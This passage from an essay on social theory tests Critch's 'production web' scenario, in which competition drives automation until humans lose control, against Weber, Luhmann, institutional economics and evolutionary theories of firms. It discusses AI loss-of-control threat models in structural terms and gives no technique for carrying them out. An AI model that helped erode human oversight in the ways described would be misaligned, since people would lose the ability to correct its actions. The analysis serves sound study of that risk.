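Critch's story depends on automated companies being faster and cheaper, so that companies that don't automate lose customers. DiMaggio and Powell's theory gives a different explanation for why every company could automate at once. A board might approve an AI project because competitors have one, consultants recommend it and investors ask about it. The two processes can look identical from outside for years.

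Recent research on AI has used the idea more than it has tested it. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulated firms with artificial agents that reason in words. One, a cautious financial firm, decides to buy AI after seeing that most of the market already has it, and picks the more expensive vendor for safety and accuracy. The paper interprets this as social pressure, but the firm's stated worry is about falling behind competitors, which could just as well mean losing sales. A simulated manager's reasoning is also poor evidence of what real managers would do.

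Financial results don't easily separate the two explanations either. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that profitability dipped and then rose (a J-curve) among companies that had integrated AI deeply, with little effect on productivity. During the dip, a company making a sound investment looks much like one that has copied a useless fashion. A better test would follow similar companies that chose not to adopt AI. If they lost customers, competition is the better explanation, but if they lost only the esteem of investors and consultants, imitation is.

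Some companies may not be automating much. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) argues that investors and partners now expect companies to show that they use AI, so some claim AI abilities they don't have. This is decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense, and it would leave people in control of the actual work. Measuring the advance of the production web by company announcements would therefore overestimate it.

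Imitation also calls for a different remedy. Critch proposes lowering competitive pressure, but that would do little to stop managers from copying one another and, judging by Powell's conditions, might give them more room to do so. Honest figures on what automation has achieved would probably help more, as would a few admired companies publicly changing course. But the effects of imitation can last, because a company that dismisses its experienced staff to follow a fashion may later be unable to operate without the software, much as the public in Weber's account can't manage without its officials.

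### An apparatus with a master and a process without one

Weber wrote that a bureaucracy "is easily made to work for anybody" who can gain control of it. An invading army needs to replace only the top officials, because everyone, including the invader, wants the trains to keep running and taxes to be collected. Dutch officials maintained the population registers under German occupation in the Second World War, which helped the occupiers find Jews to deport.

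In such cases the lower officials may be interchangeable, but the outcome depends heavily on who is at the top. Weber recalled that Otto von Bismarck spent years removing every independent-minded minister, then resigned as chancellor and was surprised to see his colleagues carry on as if someone had merely changed a part in a machine. The offices ran as before, but foreign policy changed within months, when Bismarck's successor let lapse a treaty with Russia that Bismarck had thought essential.

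A market has no top office. In the production web, the boards of directors can't change course, and replacing them all would not help, because the pressure comes from other companies. Critch's idea concerns this kind of process, which no one controls. Weber's bureaucracy obeys whoever gives the orders, which raises the separate danger that one person or group will take it over.

Weber may have exaggerated how obedient officials are. He himself reported that Frederick the Great's angry decrees abolishing serfdom came to nothing because officials ignored them as the whims of an amateur. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp seized the government quarter in Berlin with rebel troops. Senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up within five days. If software did the officials' work, leaders might no longer face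 such resistance from them, unless its developers designed it to refuse some orders.

The two dangers can also combine. *Technohybridism* (2026) suggests that organizations may grow more alike because they draw on the same few AI models. If so, whoever controls those models might hold something like a top office, though nobody set out to create one. The remedies can also conflict. A single agency with the power to slow every company's automation would address the race in Critch's story, but it would also be another office that an ambitious government might want to seize.

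## Luhmann: social systems made of communications, with people outside them

Weber explained bureaucracy by the typical motives of its officials. Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), a German sociologist and former civil servant, left officials out of his explanation. In his theory, society consists entirely of communications, and people, with their bodies and thoughts, belong to society's environment.

This sounds less strange given what Luhmann meant by a communication. In *Unlocking Luhmann*, a glossary of the theory, Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito (2021) illustrate it with a remark about the weather. A woman who says that it is raining has selected one piece of information out of many. She has also chosen to utter it, perhaps because she wants to stay at home. A rumbling stomach conveys information too, but it isn't a communication, because nobody chose to utter it. The woman's listener has to distinguish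 the rain from her reason for mentioning it. Luhmann called this understanding, and without it there is no communication. It still counts as understanding if the listener is wrong about her reason, because the conversation can continue from the mistake.

Neither of them controls where the conversation goes. Her private thoughts affect it only if someone voices them, and the next remark may rest on a meaning she never intended. Ziemann (2011) concludes that no human subject is the author of communication. Luhmann did accept that communication would stop without minds to take part in it.

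### Payments that lead to payments

A remark is over once somebody has understood it, so a conversation lasts only while each remark leads to another. Luhmann called this autopoiesis, or self-production, a term he took from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They had used it for living cells, which turn food into the proteins and membranes they are made of.

The elements of the economy are payments. A baker who buys flour has less money and must sell bread before buying more, while the miller can now pay somebody else. Each payment therefore creates both a need for further payments and the means to make them. The economy depends on flour, hunger and the baker's skill, but Luhmann placed these outside it because they are not payments.

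Luhmann thought modern society consists of several such systems, each with its own function. In medieval Europe, a noble family might own the land, judge disputes and command troops. Today the economy, law, politics, science, education, medicine and a few other systems do separate jobs, and none can do another's. Money can pay for research, for example, but it can't make the results true. Luhmann called this functional differentiation.

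Most of these systems have a binary code, a pair of values they use to sort everything they deal with. The economy's code is payment or non-payment, and the law's is legal or illegal. Each system also needs what Luhmann called programs, such as prices in the economy and statutes in law, to determine which value applies. Even if a parliament rewrote every statute, courts would still sort cases into legal and illegal.

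Systems with different codes can still depend on each other in regular ways, which Luhmann called structural coupling. For example, a contract to sell a house creates obligations under the law and a payment in the economy. Legal and economic events then proceed separately, so the buyer may resell at a profit while a court is still deciding whether the first sale was valid.

### A polluted river

In 1985 an academy of sciences in western Germany asked Luhmann to lecture on whether modern society could adjust to ecological dangers. He turned the lecture into a book, *Ecological Communication* (1986), and his answer was largely no. His main metaphor was resonance, which Bergthaller (2018) explains in *Beyond Ecological Crisis*. A singer can shatter a wine glass by hitting the glass's natural frequency, but the same note does nothing to a brick. Similarly, a social system responds only to events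 that its own code can capture.

Suppose a paper mill discharges waste into a river and the fish die. This event can appear in several systems, in a different form in each.

| System | Code | Programs | How the dead fish can appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | payment / non-payment | prices | lost sales, compensation, a discharge fee |
| Law | legal / illegal | statutes, precedents | a breach of the mill's permit |
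| Science | true / untrue | theories, methods | a finding about what killed them |
| Politics | government / opposition | party platforms | an election issue |

Before any of this can happen, somebody has to notice the fish and say so. For the economy to respond, the news must then change what someone pays or charges. Fishermen may go out of business, making fish more expensive, or the government may charge the mill for its waste. The mill's managers then compare that charge with the price of a filter. If a filter costs £50,000 a year, it is cheaper to go on polluting when the charge is £30,000, but cheaper to buy the filter when the charge is £70,000. The river may be in the same state in both cases. Managers who love the river could buy the filter even at the lower charge, but they would have to recover the extra £20,000 from customers or owners. Luhmann concluded that, as far as the economy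 is concerned, the key to ecological problems lies in the language of prices.

The same steps apply to a harm that isn't reflected in any price or law. Bergthaller mentions plasticizers, chemicals that soften plastic, which researchers have linked to cancer. Before anyone suspects such a link, a patient feels pain and tells a doctor. Treatment leads to bills, so the illness enters the economy, but nothing in the bills identifies the plasticizer, and its price stays the same. No statute forbids it, so the patient has no legal case. Researchers have to suspect the chemical, find money for a study and publish the result before journalists can report it and regulators, courts or insurers can make the chemical more expensive. Until then, even a well-meaning manufacturer will keep buying it.

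Loss of human control in Critch's production web would be even harder to register. There would be no patients to count, and the loss would first appear in a company's accounts as a saving on salaries. Insurers could in principle charge more to cover companies that nobody can supervise, but they would first need a way to estimate the danger.

### No agents, or agents whose identity matters little

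Critch treats agents as replaceable occupants of roles. Luhmann's social systems have no occupants to replace, because their elements are communications such as payments and court rulings. An action is something participants attribute to somebody afterward, so that they know whom to answer. When a trading program buys shares overnight, the broker attributes the purchase to the fund that owns the program, even if everyone at the fund was asleep.

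Luhmann's theory supports only part of Critch's view, though it may seem like a more extreme version of it. Luhmann argued that payments will go on leading to payments, whoever makes them, but this doesn't mean they will lead to the same result. An economy of small workshops consists of payments just as much as an economy of automated factories does. In Luhmann's account of social change, individuals supply unexpected ideas, and chance partly determines which ones catch on. He therefore gives no reason to expect automation to win in every version of Critch's story. For that, Critch needs Marx's argument about competition. The baker's need to earn before paying again is also a weak control loop at most, because it keeps money moving without returning the economy to any particular course.

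Luhmann's theory bears more directly on remedies, such as Critch's proposal to give every agent strong preferences against the marginalization of humans. For Luhmann, a preference has no social effect until someone turns it into a payment, a lawsuit, a vote or some other communication that leads to further communication. He thought the environmental movement's fear and moral outrage were at best ineffective for much the same reason.

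### Why nobody can steer the whole

An environment ministry cannot direct the rest of society, because it is itself part of the political system. Companies treat its orders as costs, and judges treat them as law. Luhmann wrote, "The whole cannot be a part of the whole at the same time." Anyone who claims to act for all of society is still one participant among others and has opponents.

The effects of an intervention can also grow or shrink as they pass between systems. Bergthaller quotes Luhmann's example of payments to a politician that are trivial for the economy but cause a political scandal. Luhmann worried about too much resonance as well as too little. Politicians eager to show concern might burden companies and courts so heavily that neither could deal with the original problem.

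Luhmann's theory complicates Critch's claim that changing the structure may be easier than changing the agents. In his view, legislators can change programs, such as a tax rate or a safety standard, but they can't replace the codes or bring all the systems under central control. They also can't be sure how other systems will respond. AI companies would treat a law meant to slow the race between them as a cost, and some might avoid it by merging or moving abroad.

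Luhmann's doubts go too far, though. The Factory Acts eventually shortened children's working hours, as their supporters intended. Damage to the ozone layer is a closer test. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the layer, a harm that no price or law reflected at the time. In 1987, a year after Luhmann's book, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase down the worst of these gases, and later amendments ended nearly all production. Each system did respond in its own terms, with studies, statutes, quotas and taxes, and together the responses were enough. It helped that few companies made the gases and that substitutes were on the way.

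Bergthaller thinks Luhmann's prediction has held up well, because decades of environmental laws, green products and school lessons haven't produced the revolution the movement hoped for. That's a fair description of climate policy. But a prediction that society's responses will be insufficient is hard to prove wrong, because some environmental problem will always remain.

The dissertation chapter *Niklas Luhmann's Communicative Systems Theory Framework* points out that *Ecological Communication* ignores organizations and concentrates on society as a whole. This omission may partly explain why Luhmann was so pessimistic, because a chemical company's board can negotiate and sign an agreement, while the economy as a whole cannot.

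### Habermas's objection and two others

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued with Luhmann from 1971, when they published a book together, until the 1990s. In *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), Habermas objected that Luhmann had put the system where philosophers used to put the person, and that his theory therefore left out people who give one another reasons and can reach agreement.

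Harste (2020), in *Law and Morality*, discusses the dispute between Habermas and Luhmann as it applies to the courts. For Habermas, following legal procedure makes a decision legitimate only if the procedure is open to moral argument. Luhmann answered that it may or may not be open. He had argued in 1969 that procedures work largely by wearing down conflict, reducing a grievance to narrow claims until the loser is alone with it and gives up.

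Luhmann answered the objection that his theory loses the person by saying that the environment is no less important than the system. He added that people who are not parts of society are freer, including free to be irrational and immoral. This answers the suspicion that he held people in contempt, but it doesn't answer Habermas's point. Sometimes an argument changes a law because legislators find it convincing. If a theory leaves out their judgment, we can use it to record that the argument succeeded but not to explain why. Luhmann's theory also gives no reason to prefer a society that keeps people alive. Critch, who aims to prevent extinction, would have to find that reason elsewhere.

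Critics also complain that nobody can test the theory. Luhmann came close to agreeing in his foreword to the glossary, where he wrote that sociology needs "a new way of dealing with what one already knows" more than it needs new data. His followers can explain almost anything. If the mill buys a filter at a loss, they can say that it was protecting its reputation and so its future sales. A test is possible if researchers decide beforehand what counts as a price. If the theory is right, firms should respond the same way to a given charge on waste whether the government presents it as protecting rivers or as raising money. If they cut their waste much more when it is presented as protecting rivers, something besides the price has affected them.

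The theory is weakest on power, which Luhmann treated mainly as the political system's means of getting people to accept decisions. That makes it hard to describe a billionaire who owns newspapers and finances parties. Baraldi and colleagues write that class differences persist and that functional differentiation strengthens them, although they no longer determine how society is organized. This description includes inequality but gives little indication of who defends it. Fred Block's argument about business confidence is also a problem for Luhmann, because if investors can make an elected government back down, the economy has some of the primacy that he denied to every system.

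### Do language models take part in communication?

Elena Esposito, a sociologist who studied with Luhmann and helped write the glossary, has extended his theory to software. If a communication is complete when the receiver understands it, the sender may not need a mind. In *Artificial Communication* (2022), she argued that machines contribute to social intelligence because people have learned to communicate with them, and that it is misleading to say the machines think as people do. A program can take part in communication if its output is neither random nor fully predictable, so that a reader can learn something from it.

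In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Esposito applied this to ChatGPT, whose answers people use to produce information relevant to them. In *Answer engines and other communication partners* (2026), she called language models a new phase in the evolution of communication. A chatbot composes a reply to the person asking, unlike a printed book, which gives every reader the same text.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, accepts that model outputs enter communication but thinks Luhmann and Esposito leave out the norms that govern it. When a person asserts something, others can ask for her reasons and hold her to what she said. A model makes no such commitment, so the human user does all the judging and bears all the responsibility. Fenoglio argues that a more capable model would be in the same position, because what it lacks is standing among people, not ability. The paper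 leaves open whether future institutions might give machines that standing.

Exchanges between two models are a harder case. In *When Programmes Disagree About Programmes* (2026), Fenoglio examines one between ChatGPT and Gemini, moderated by a user, and asks when such exchanges have consequences as communication. The question matters to organizations in which programs increasingly prepare or filter decisions. Fenoglio answers that conventions emerging among models become norms only if people adopt them at some stage.

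Luhmann's definition of communication might include some exchanges with software. Suppose a purchasing program receives an offer, treats the seller's "final price" as a bluff and replies with a lower bid. It has distinguished what the seller said from the reason for saying it, which is how Luhmann defined understanding, though he assumed minds would be involved. The payment that follows counts in the economy whether or not the program understood anything. If the goods never arrive, however, the owner has to go to court because the program can't sue.

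## Institutional economics: rules that outlast the people who made them

That owner can sue because contract law and courts already exist, and both are much older than anyone involved in the sale. Institutional economists ask why such arrangements outlive their founders. Some of their answers suggest that the people in an institution are replaceable, while others suggest that a few people, at the right moment, can have a lasting influence on everyone who comes later.

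### Rules, players and enforcement

Douglass North, in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990), defined institutions as the rules of the game in a society, both formal, such as property law, and informal, such as codes of conduct. Organizations such as firms, parties and unions are the players. North argued that rules persist partly because the players invest in them. A complicated tax code, for example, creates work for tax advisers, who train for years to understand it and then have good reason to oppose a simpler one. Informal rules can outlast a change of constitution because people learn them from parents and neighbors.

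But a written rule has no effect unless someone enforces it, and North's definition doesn't explain why judges and police officers do so. Greif and Laitin (2004) approached this problem through game theory in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*. An institution is self-enforcing if each person does best by following it as long as the others do. Drivers keep to one side of the road even where there are no police, since anyone who switches risks a crash. The rule outlasts the people who chose it because every new driver has the same reason to comply.

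Greif and Laitin also explain why a rule can survive some change in its surroundings. People rarely know all the facts that made the rule sensible, so they use other people's behavior as a guide. They have little attention to spare for rethinking routine choices, and those who do notice the change can't easily get everyone to switch to a new rule at once. *Institutions, Organizations, and Interests* notes that this approach is somewhat less clear than North's, since his rules are easier to identify than Greif's combination of rules, beliefs, norms and organizations.

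### How early chance can fix an outcome

Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, so drivers' incentives explain why a country keeps to its side of the road, but not which side that is. Economists call a process path-dependent if early events, including chance events, have an important influence on its outcome. A common cause is increasing returns, meaning here that an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, which benefit more from a track gauge when more connecting lines use it.

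Arthur (1983) modeled a contest between two technologies, A and B, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of a much-cited 1989 article. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Each permanently adopts whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment.

Suppose half of buyers prefer technology A by 5 points and half prefer technology B by 5, and each sale of a technology makes it worth 2 points more to every later buyer. At first, all buyers follow their own taste. But once A is three sales ahead, its lead is worth 6 points, which outweighs the 5-point preference of B's supporters, so every later buyer chooses A. The same happens for B if it gets three sales ahead first.

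| A's lead, in buyers | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that A takes the market | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 |

Until the market locks in, each buyer moves the odds by a sixth. Lock-in takes nine buyers on average, and thousands of later buyers could then change places without affecting whether A or B wins. Reversing the outcome also becomes more expensive over time. Just after A gets three ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 point would persuade the next supporter of B to buy B, which would reopen the contest. After twenty more sales of A, persuading that buyer would take more than 41 points.

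These results depend on buyers having different tastes and on increasing returns that don't run out. If popularity made a technology less attractive, perhaps by driving up the price of its materials, the two technologies would end up with equal shares whichever buyers came first. They could also share the market if the benefits of popularity leveled off.

If all buyers had the same tastes, the order in which they bought would make no difference, so the market would be agent-agnostic from the first sale. It could still end up with the worse technology. Suppose technology A is worth 10 points and gains 1 with each sale, while technology B is worth 8 and gains 3. Every buyer picks A. After ten sales A is worth 20 points, but B would have been worth 38.

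### The typewriter dispute

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economic historian Paul David, made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of path dependence. According to the economist Brian Arthur, Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming. Offices kept buying QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too. QWERTY therefore survived long after jamming stopped being a problem. August Dvorak patented a layout in 1936 that he believed was faster, but few people switched. David concluded that typists were stuck with an inferior keyboard.

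Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Supporters of Dvorak's layout relied heavily on a 1944 US Navy study. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a page by an advocate, fourteen typists needed an average of 52 hours to regain their old speed on the new layout, and finished the study 74 percent faster. But Dvorak himself seems to have been involved in that study. In a 1956 government test, retrained typists did no better than typists given extra practice on QWERTY. In the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite, the advantage of Dvorak's layout was roughly 2 to 6 percent.

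An advantage of 5 percent would make up for 52 hours of retraining after about 1,100 hours of typing, or half a year of full-time work. That might be worthwhile for the typist, but an employer who paid for the training could lose the typist to another firm before then. If the advantage had really been 74 percent, somebody would surely have found a way to profit from it. So Liebowitz and Margolis have the better case on whether the world ended up with a bad keyboard. Their evidence is much weaker against the claim that early events determined which keyboard became standard, because chance can also determine the outcome when two keyboards are about equally good.

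### Old elites under new rules

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2006 that QWERTY-style lock-in cannot explain why economic institutions stay the same while political ones change. After the American Civil War, slavery ended and former slaves gained the vote. Yet the South kept its large plantations and its low-paid, poorly educated workforce, and remained relatively poor until the mid-twentieth century.

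In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) explained this by distinguishing the formal power a constitution grants from the informal power that comes from money, weapons and organization. In their model, a small elite and a much larger group of citizens compete every year.

1. Members of both groups decide how much to spend on informal power, for example on lobbying, bribery or armed gangs.
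2. Chance determines how well the citizens organize that year.
3. The group with more power in total wins. In a democracy, the citizens get a fixed bonus.
4. The winners choose this year's economic institutions, either a free labor market or forced low wages, and next year's political regime.

Only the elite ends up spending, because each of its members has far more to gain than any worker does. If ten landowners can force the wages of 1,000 workers down from 10 dollars to 6, each worker loses 4 dollars and each landowner gains 400.

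The landowners spend until another dollar would add only a dollar to their expected gains. Suppose that under a dictatorship they stop at 30 dollars each and win 60 percent of the time. Democracy then gives the citizens a bonus equal to 20 dollars of spending by each landowner. If the landowners still spent 30 dollars each, they would win less often, but another dollar would now add more than a dollar to their expected gains. They therefore raise their spending to 50 dollars each, which cancels the bonus, and again win 60 percent of the time. The workers can now vote, but they are no more likely than before to get a free labor market.

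Democracy may even make low wages more likely. If it is harder to overthrow a democracy than to influence its economic policy, the elite may spend so much trying to restore the dictatorship that it secures low wages more often than it did under the dictatorship. Acemoglu and Robinson call this captured democracy.

The offset is complete only if a dollar buys as much influence in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If bribes and violence work less well in a democracy, the elite recovers only part of what it lost. The same is true if each additional dollar is harder for the elite to spare than the last. A somewhat larger bonus for the citizens can backfire because it gives the elite more reason to fight democracy, but a very large one can make the fight not worthwhile, and democracy may then last.

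Simultaneous economic reform also helps, because it leaves the elite with less to gain. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast the South with England after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained power and old trading monopolies lost their privileges. In the South, dividing the plantations among the freed people might have had a similar effect, since the landowners would have lost both their motive and their money.

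This counts against Critch's suggestion that changing the structure may be easier than changing the agents, at least where reformers change one part of the structure and leave the losers rich. The elite's spending works as a control loop that can keep wages low even when the constitution changes completely. But the model doesn't show that the elite's members are replaceable, because they are the same people throughout. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that new elites took over in much of Africa after independence, and in Bolivia and Mexico, and repeated the worst practices of the old ones. Those cases look more agent-agnostic, but the model doesn't explain them.

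### How stable institutions weaken or strengthen themselves

A locked-in technology gets harder to displace with every sale. An institution can become entrenched in a similar way, but Greif and Laitin show that it can also become more fragile while everyone still follows its rules. This happens when the institution slowly changes what they call a quasi-parameter, a condition such as wealth or group loyalty that people treat as fixed.

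They illustrate this with a repeated game between two players. In one version, each player earns 10 points per round while both cooperate. A player who betrays the other gets 5 extra points once, and after that neither earns anything. Both value a point in the next round at 60 percent of a point now, so endless cooperation is worth 25 points (10 + 6 + 3.6 and so on), compared with 15 for betrayal. Now suppose that each round of cooperation lowers the next round's payoff by 1, and that the players expect to keep earning whatever they earn in the current round.

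| Round | Payoff from cooperating | Value of continuing | Value of betraying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| 4 | 7 | 17.5 | 12 |
| 7 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| 8 | 3 | 7.5 | 8 |

An observer would see seven rounds of unbroken cooperation and then a sudden collapse. Those seven rounds would have looked the same if the payoff had been rising instead, even though the institution would have been growing stronger. So a process that has lasted may be getting stronger or nearing collapse, and its duration alone doesn't show which.

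An institution can grow stronger without serving people better. State pensions help people live longer and give them less reason to have children to support them in old age. As the ratio of pensioners to workers rises, each person can expect to get less from the system. But pensioners also make up more of the electorate, so the system becomes harder to cut.

Greif and Laitin's main historical example compares medieval Genoa with Venice. Genoa's two leading clans kept the peace because each feared the other's fighters. Peace brought trade, which made control of the city more valuable, so the clans invested in fortified houses and armed followers. From 1154 the emperor Frederick Barbarossa was their common enemy. When civil wars in Germany drew him away in 1164, Genoa fell into a long civil war, even though it had been peaceful before 1154 without an outside threat.

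In 1194 Genoa began hiring an outsider, the podestà, to govern for a year with his own soldiers. He collected his pay at the end of his term, and a clan that seized the city would have had no reason to pay him, so he could credibly threaten to fight any clan that tried to seize it. This restored the peace, but the clans kept arming, and eventually the new system collapsed as well.

In Venice, each clan expected all the others to unite against any clan that tried to seize power. To choose a doge, the head of the city, Venice drew a committee of thirty by lot and then went through nine more rounds of lots and delegation. No family could have more than one member on a committee. Other officials served short terms, and all the important clans shared in the profits of government. A private army was therefore of little use, and the clans gradually mattered less. Venice had deliberately made its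 officeholders more interchangeable, which gave the clans less reason to fight over the offices.

Greif and Laitin acknowledge the risk of circular reasoning, because any institution that collapsed can look self-undermining in hindsight. They suggest checking whether marriages between clans became more common in Venice than in Genoa. They also made a stricter test possible by forecasting that the political divide between Estonians and Russian speakers in Estonia would weaken over the long term as young Russian speakers learned Estonian.

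The divide has lasted so far. Riots broke out in 2007 when the government moved a Soviet war memorial, and in 2025 Estonia's parliament took the vote in local elections away from Russian citizens living in the country. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a major reason for that decision. Greif and Laitin may therefore have been right about the effects of learning Estonian but wrong about the divide.

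### When the occupants matter

In Arthur's market, the first buyer changes the odds by a sixth, while the thousandth almost certainly doesn't change them. A researcher would therefore find the process agent-agnostic after swapping late buyers, but not after swapping the first few. Greif and Laitin's work suggests that individuals can become important again once an institution has weakened. Genoa could probably have survived a reckless clan leader more easily in the 1140s than in 1164.

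Critch's retellings of the production web change which jobs software takes over first, but they all end the same way. This assumes that the order of events does not affect the final outcome, as is true in Arthur's model when returns are not increasing. But the production web seems to have increasing returns, because automated companies prefer automated partners. Arthur's model would then predict that companies settle on one way of dealing with each other, but not which one.

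Suppose a few large early firms accepted only contracts that a person had approved. If enough of their trading partners did the same, human approval could become the standard, and a company that dropped it would have trouble finding anyone to trade with. But competition would also weed out slow firms, so the standard would survive only if the delay cost companies less than losing their partners would. Setting such a standard would be easiest at the beginning, when few people would know which standards were going to matter.

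## Evolutionary theories of firms and states: competition as a filter

If competition weeds out slow firms, an industry can become faster even if no firm speeds up. Armen Alchian used this idea in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Economists usually assumed that a firm chooses whatever earns the most profit. Alchian objected that managers can't do this when the future is uncertain, because one choice may have a higher average return and another a lower risk of ruin, and it makes no sense to ask which of them maximizes profit. But he thought economists could still predict a good deal, because only firms that make profits survive, whatever their managers were thinking.

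Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has gas stations, so soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might think their drivers had planned well. If the gas stations move to another road, some of the stranded drivers can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

He applied the same reasoning to a rise in wages, which favors firms that use less labor. As an invented example, suppose an industry is split evenly between two kinds of laundry, each with sales of $1,000 a week.

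| | Workers | Machines and other costs | Profit at a weekly wage of $60 | Profit at $75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand laundry | 10 | $300 | $100 | −$50 |
| Machine laundry | 6 | $540 | $100 | $10 |

If a survey asked the owners whether higher wages had made them cut staff, they could all truthfully say no. But the hand laundries would still close, and the industry would fall from 8 workers per $1,000 of sales to 6.

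Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that competition entitles economists to treat firms as if they maximized profit. Alchian's argument supports only a weaker claim, because a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals. He compared competition to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." *One analogy can hide another* (2009) notes that both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximization have nevertheless claimed his article for their side.

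Survival may also be due to luck. Alchian borrowed an example from Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day. After the first toss, each pair plays until their scores are first tied. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company's survival for a hundred years is therefore weak evidence of good management unless we know how many similar companies started with it.

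### What a firm passes on

A filter on firms has a lasting effect only if firms keep doing what made them succeed. Alchian's travelers stay on the same roads. If they picked a new road every morning, finding gas one day wouldn't help them the next, and no pattern would build up.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), argued that firms operate through routines, their regular ways of doing things. A bank has a routine for checking loan applications, and an airline has one for getting a plane ready for its next flight. Employees often know their own part by habit and couldn't write it down, but newcomers pick it up from colleagues, so the routine outlasts the people who perform it. A routine can also be a truce between managers and workers who have stopped arguing about who does what, and changing it might restart the argument.

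Nelson and Winter compared routines to genes, and described how an industry's routines change:

1. A firm keeps its routines as long as its profits are satisfactory.
2. When profits fall too low, it searches for something better, either by improving its own methods or by copying a rival's.
3. It adopts what it finds if that looks more profitable than the old method.
4. Profitable firms expand and unprofitable ones shrink, so the better routines govern a growing share of the industry.
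5. The expansion changes prices and wages, which lowers some firms' profits and sets off more searching.

They simulated a version of this, and output and wages grew roughly as in the United States between 1909 and 1949, though none of the simulated firms maximized anything. The growth figures therefore don't require maximizing firms. But a standard model with maximizing firms fits the same figures, so the simulation doesn't show that real firms search this way.

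The comparison with genes is loose. Animals can't copy each other's inherited traits, but a firm can copy a rival's pricing and pass on improvements it made last year. The copies are often poor because a manager who imitates a successful competitor may not know which of its habits made it successful. Alchian pointed out that bad imitators sometimes hit on something better by accident, and others then copy them.

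### Organizations that can't change in time

In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Michael Hannan and John Freeman doubted that organizations change themselves very effectively, partly because organizations have already spent money on specialized plant and staff, their leaders get only some of the relevant information, and departments that would lose from a change resist it. They proposed studying whole populations of organizations, such as all the restaurants in a city, to see which kinds open and which close, whereas most of their fellow sociologists studied how organizations adapt to their surroundings.

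In a second article, published in 1984, Hannan and Freeman argued that inertia is itself a product of selection. Customers and investors prefer organizations that deliver consistent quality and can account for their spending. This requires stable procedures, which are hard to change. An organization that replaces its basic technology or stated goals becomes less reliable for a while, so its risk of failing rises even if the change is a good idea. In *The evolution of inertia* (2004), Hannan, Pólos and Carroll proved a formal version of the argument. They showed that if no new organizations enter a population, the typical survivor becomes more inert as time passes.

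Both sides can cite the photographic film industry. A Kodak engineer built a digital camera in 1975, but the company kept depending on film and filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Its Japanese rival Fujifilm moved into medical equipment, materials for screens and cosmetics, and prospered. Data on larger numbers of organizations are also mixed. Jitendra Singh, Robert House and David Tucker found in 1986 that among voluntary social service organizations in Toronto, some kinds of change raised the risk of closing and others lowered it. Inertia is therefore a tendency whose strength depends on the kind of change.

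The market for film collapsed regardless of what Kodak and Fujifilm did. A forecaster could have treated the two companies as interchangeable when predicting film sales, but would have had to tell them apart to predict which would still be a large employer in 2020.

### Competition among societies

In a 2015 article, the political scientist Allan Dafoe applied the idea of a filter to whole societies, taking up an old dispute between technological determinists and constructivists. Determinists think technology develops largely along its own path and reshapes society as it goes. Constructivists think people decide what to build and how to use it, and that even the bicycle might have turned out differently. By 2015, most scholars used "determinism" only as a criticism. Dafoe thought the determinists had noticed something real but hadn't explained it, since machines can't change society by themselves.

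Dafoe's explanation, military-economic adaptationism, is that economic and military competition narrow the paths societies can take with technology. In a February 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he cited the constructivist saying that technology opens a door but forces nobody through it, and replied that competition "forces us through." Any group can ignore a new technology at first, but if one group uses it and becomes richer or better armed, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

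Dafoe's main case is Japan. In the seventeenth century its military rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, brought gunsmiths together under their control and paid them not to make guns. Japan kept a feudal order headed by samurai for about two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon, demanded trade and promised to return. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government imported Western industry and weapons as fast as it could.

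Dafoe goes too far in saying that Japan lost gun technology. The historian David Howell showed in 2009 that farmers kept using large numbers of guns against wild boar and other pests. But Japan's guns had fallen behind, and Perry's visit is an unusually clear example of outside force. Japan's case also shows how long a society can resist when it is hard to reach. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that a country on the open steppes of Asia couldn't have waited two centuries.

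Dafoe took a second case, the British electricity supply, from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which suited its preference for local government, until they became too expensive in wartime. Parliament set up a national grid in 1926, after the First World War had shown how wasteful the local stations were, although Dafoe dated the change to the Second World War in the interview. No foreign power imposed the grid on Britain, so the pressure worked through people's anticipation of the harm that falling behind would do.

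Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel so that they don't have to crash a plane, and governments similarly reform before they lose a war. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection, and it explains why competition can be powerful even where wars and bankruptcies are rare. It also makes the theory harder to test, as Dafoe accepts, because a government that builds railways out of fear looks much like one that builds them out of admiration for its neighbors.

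### Why both sides can be right

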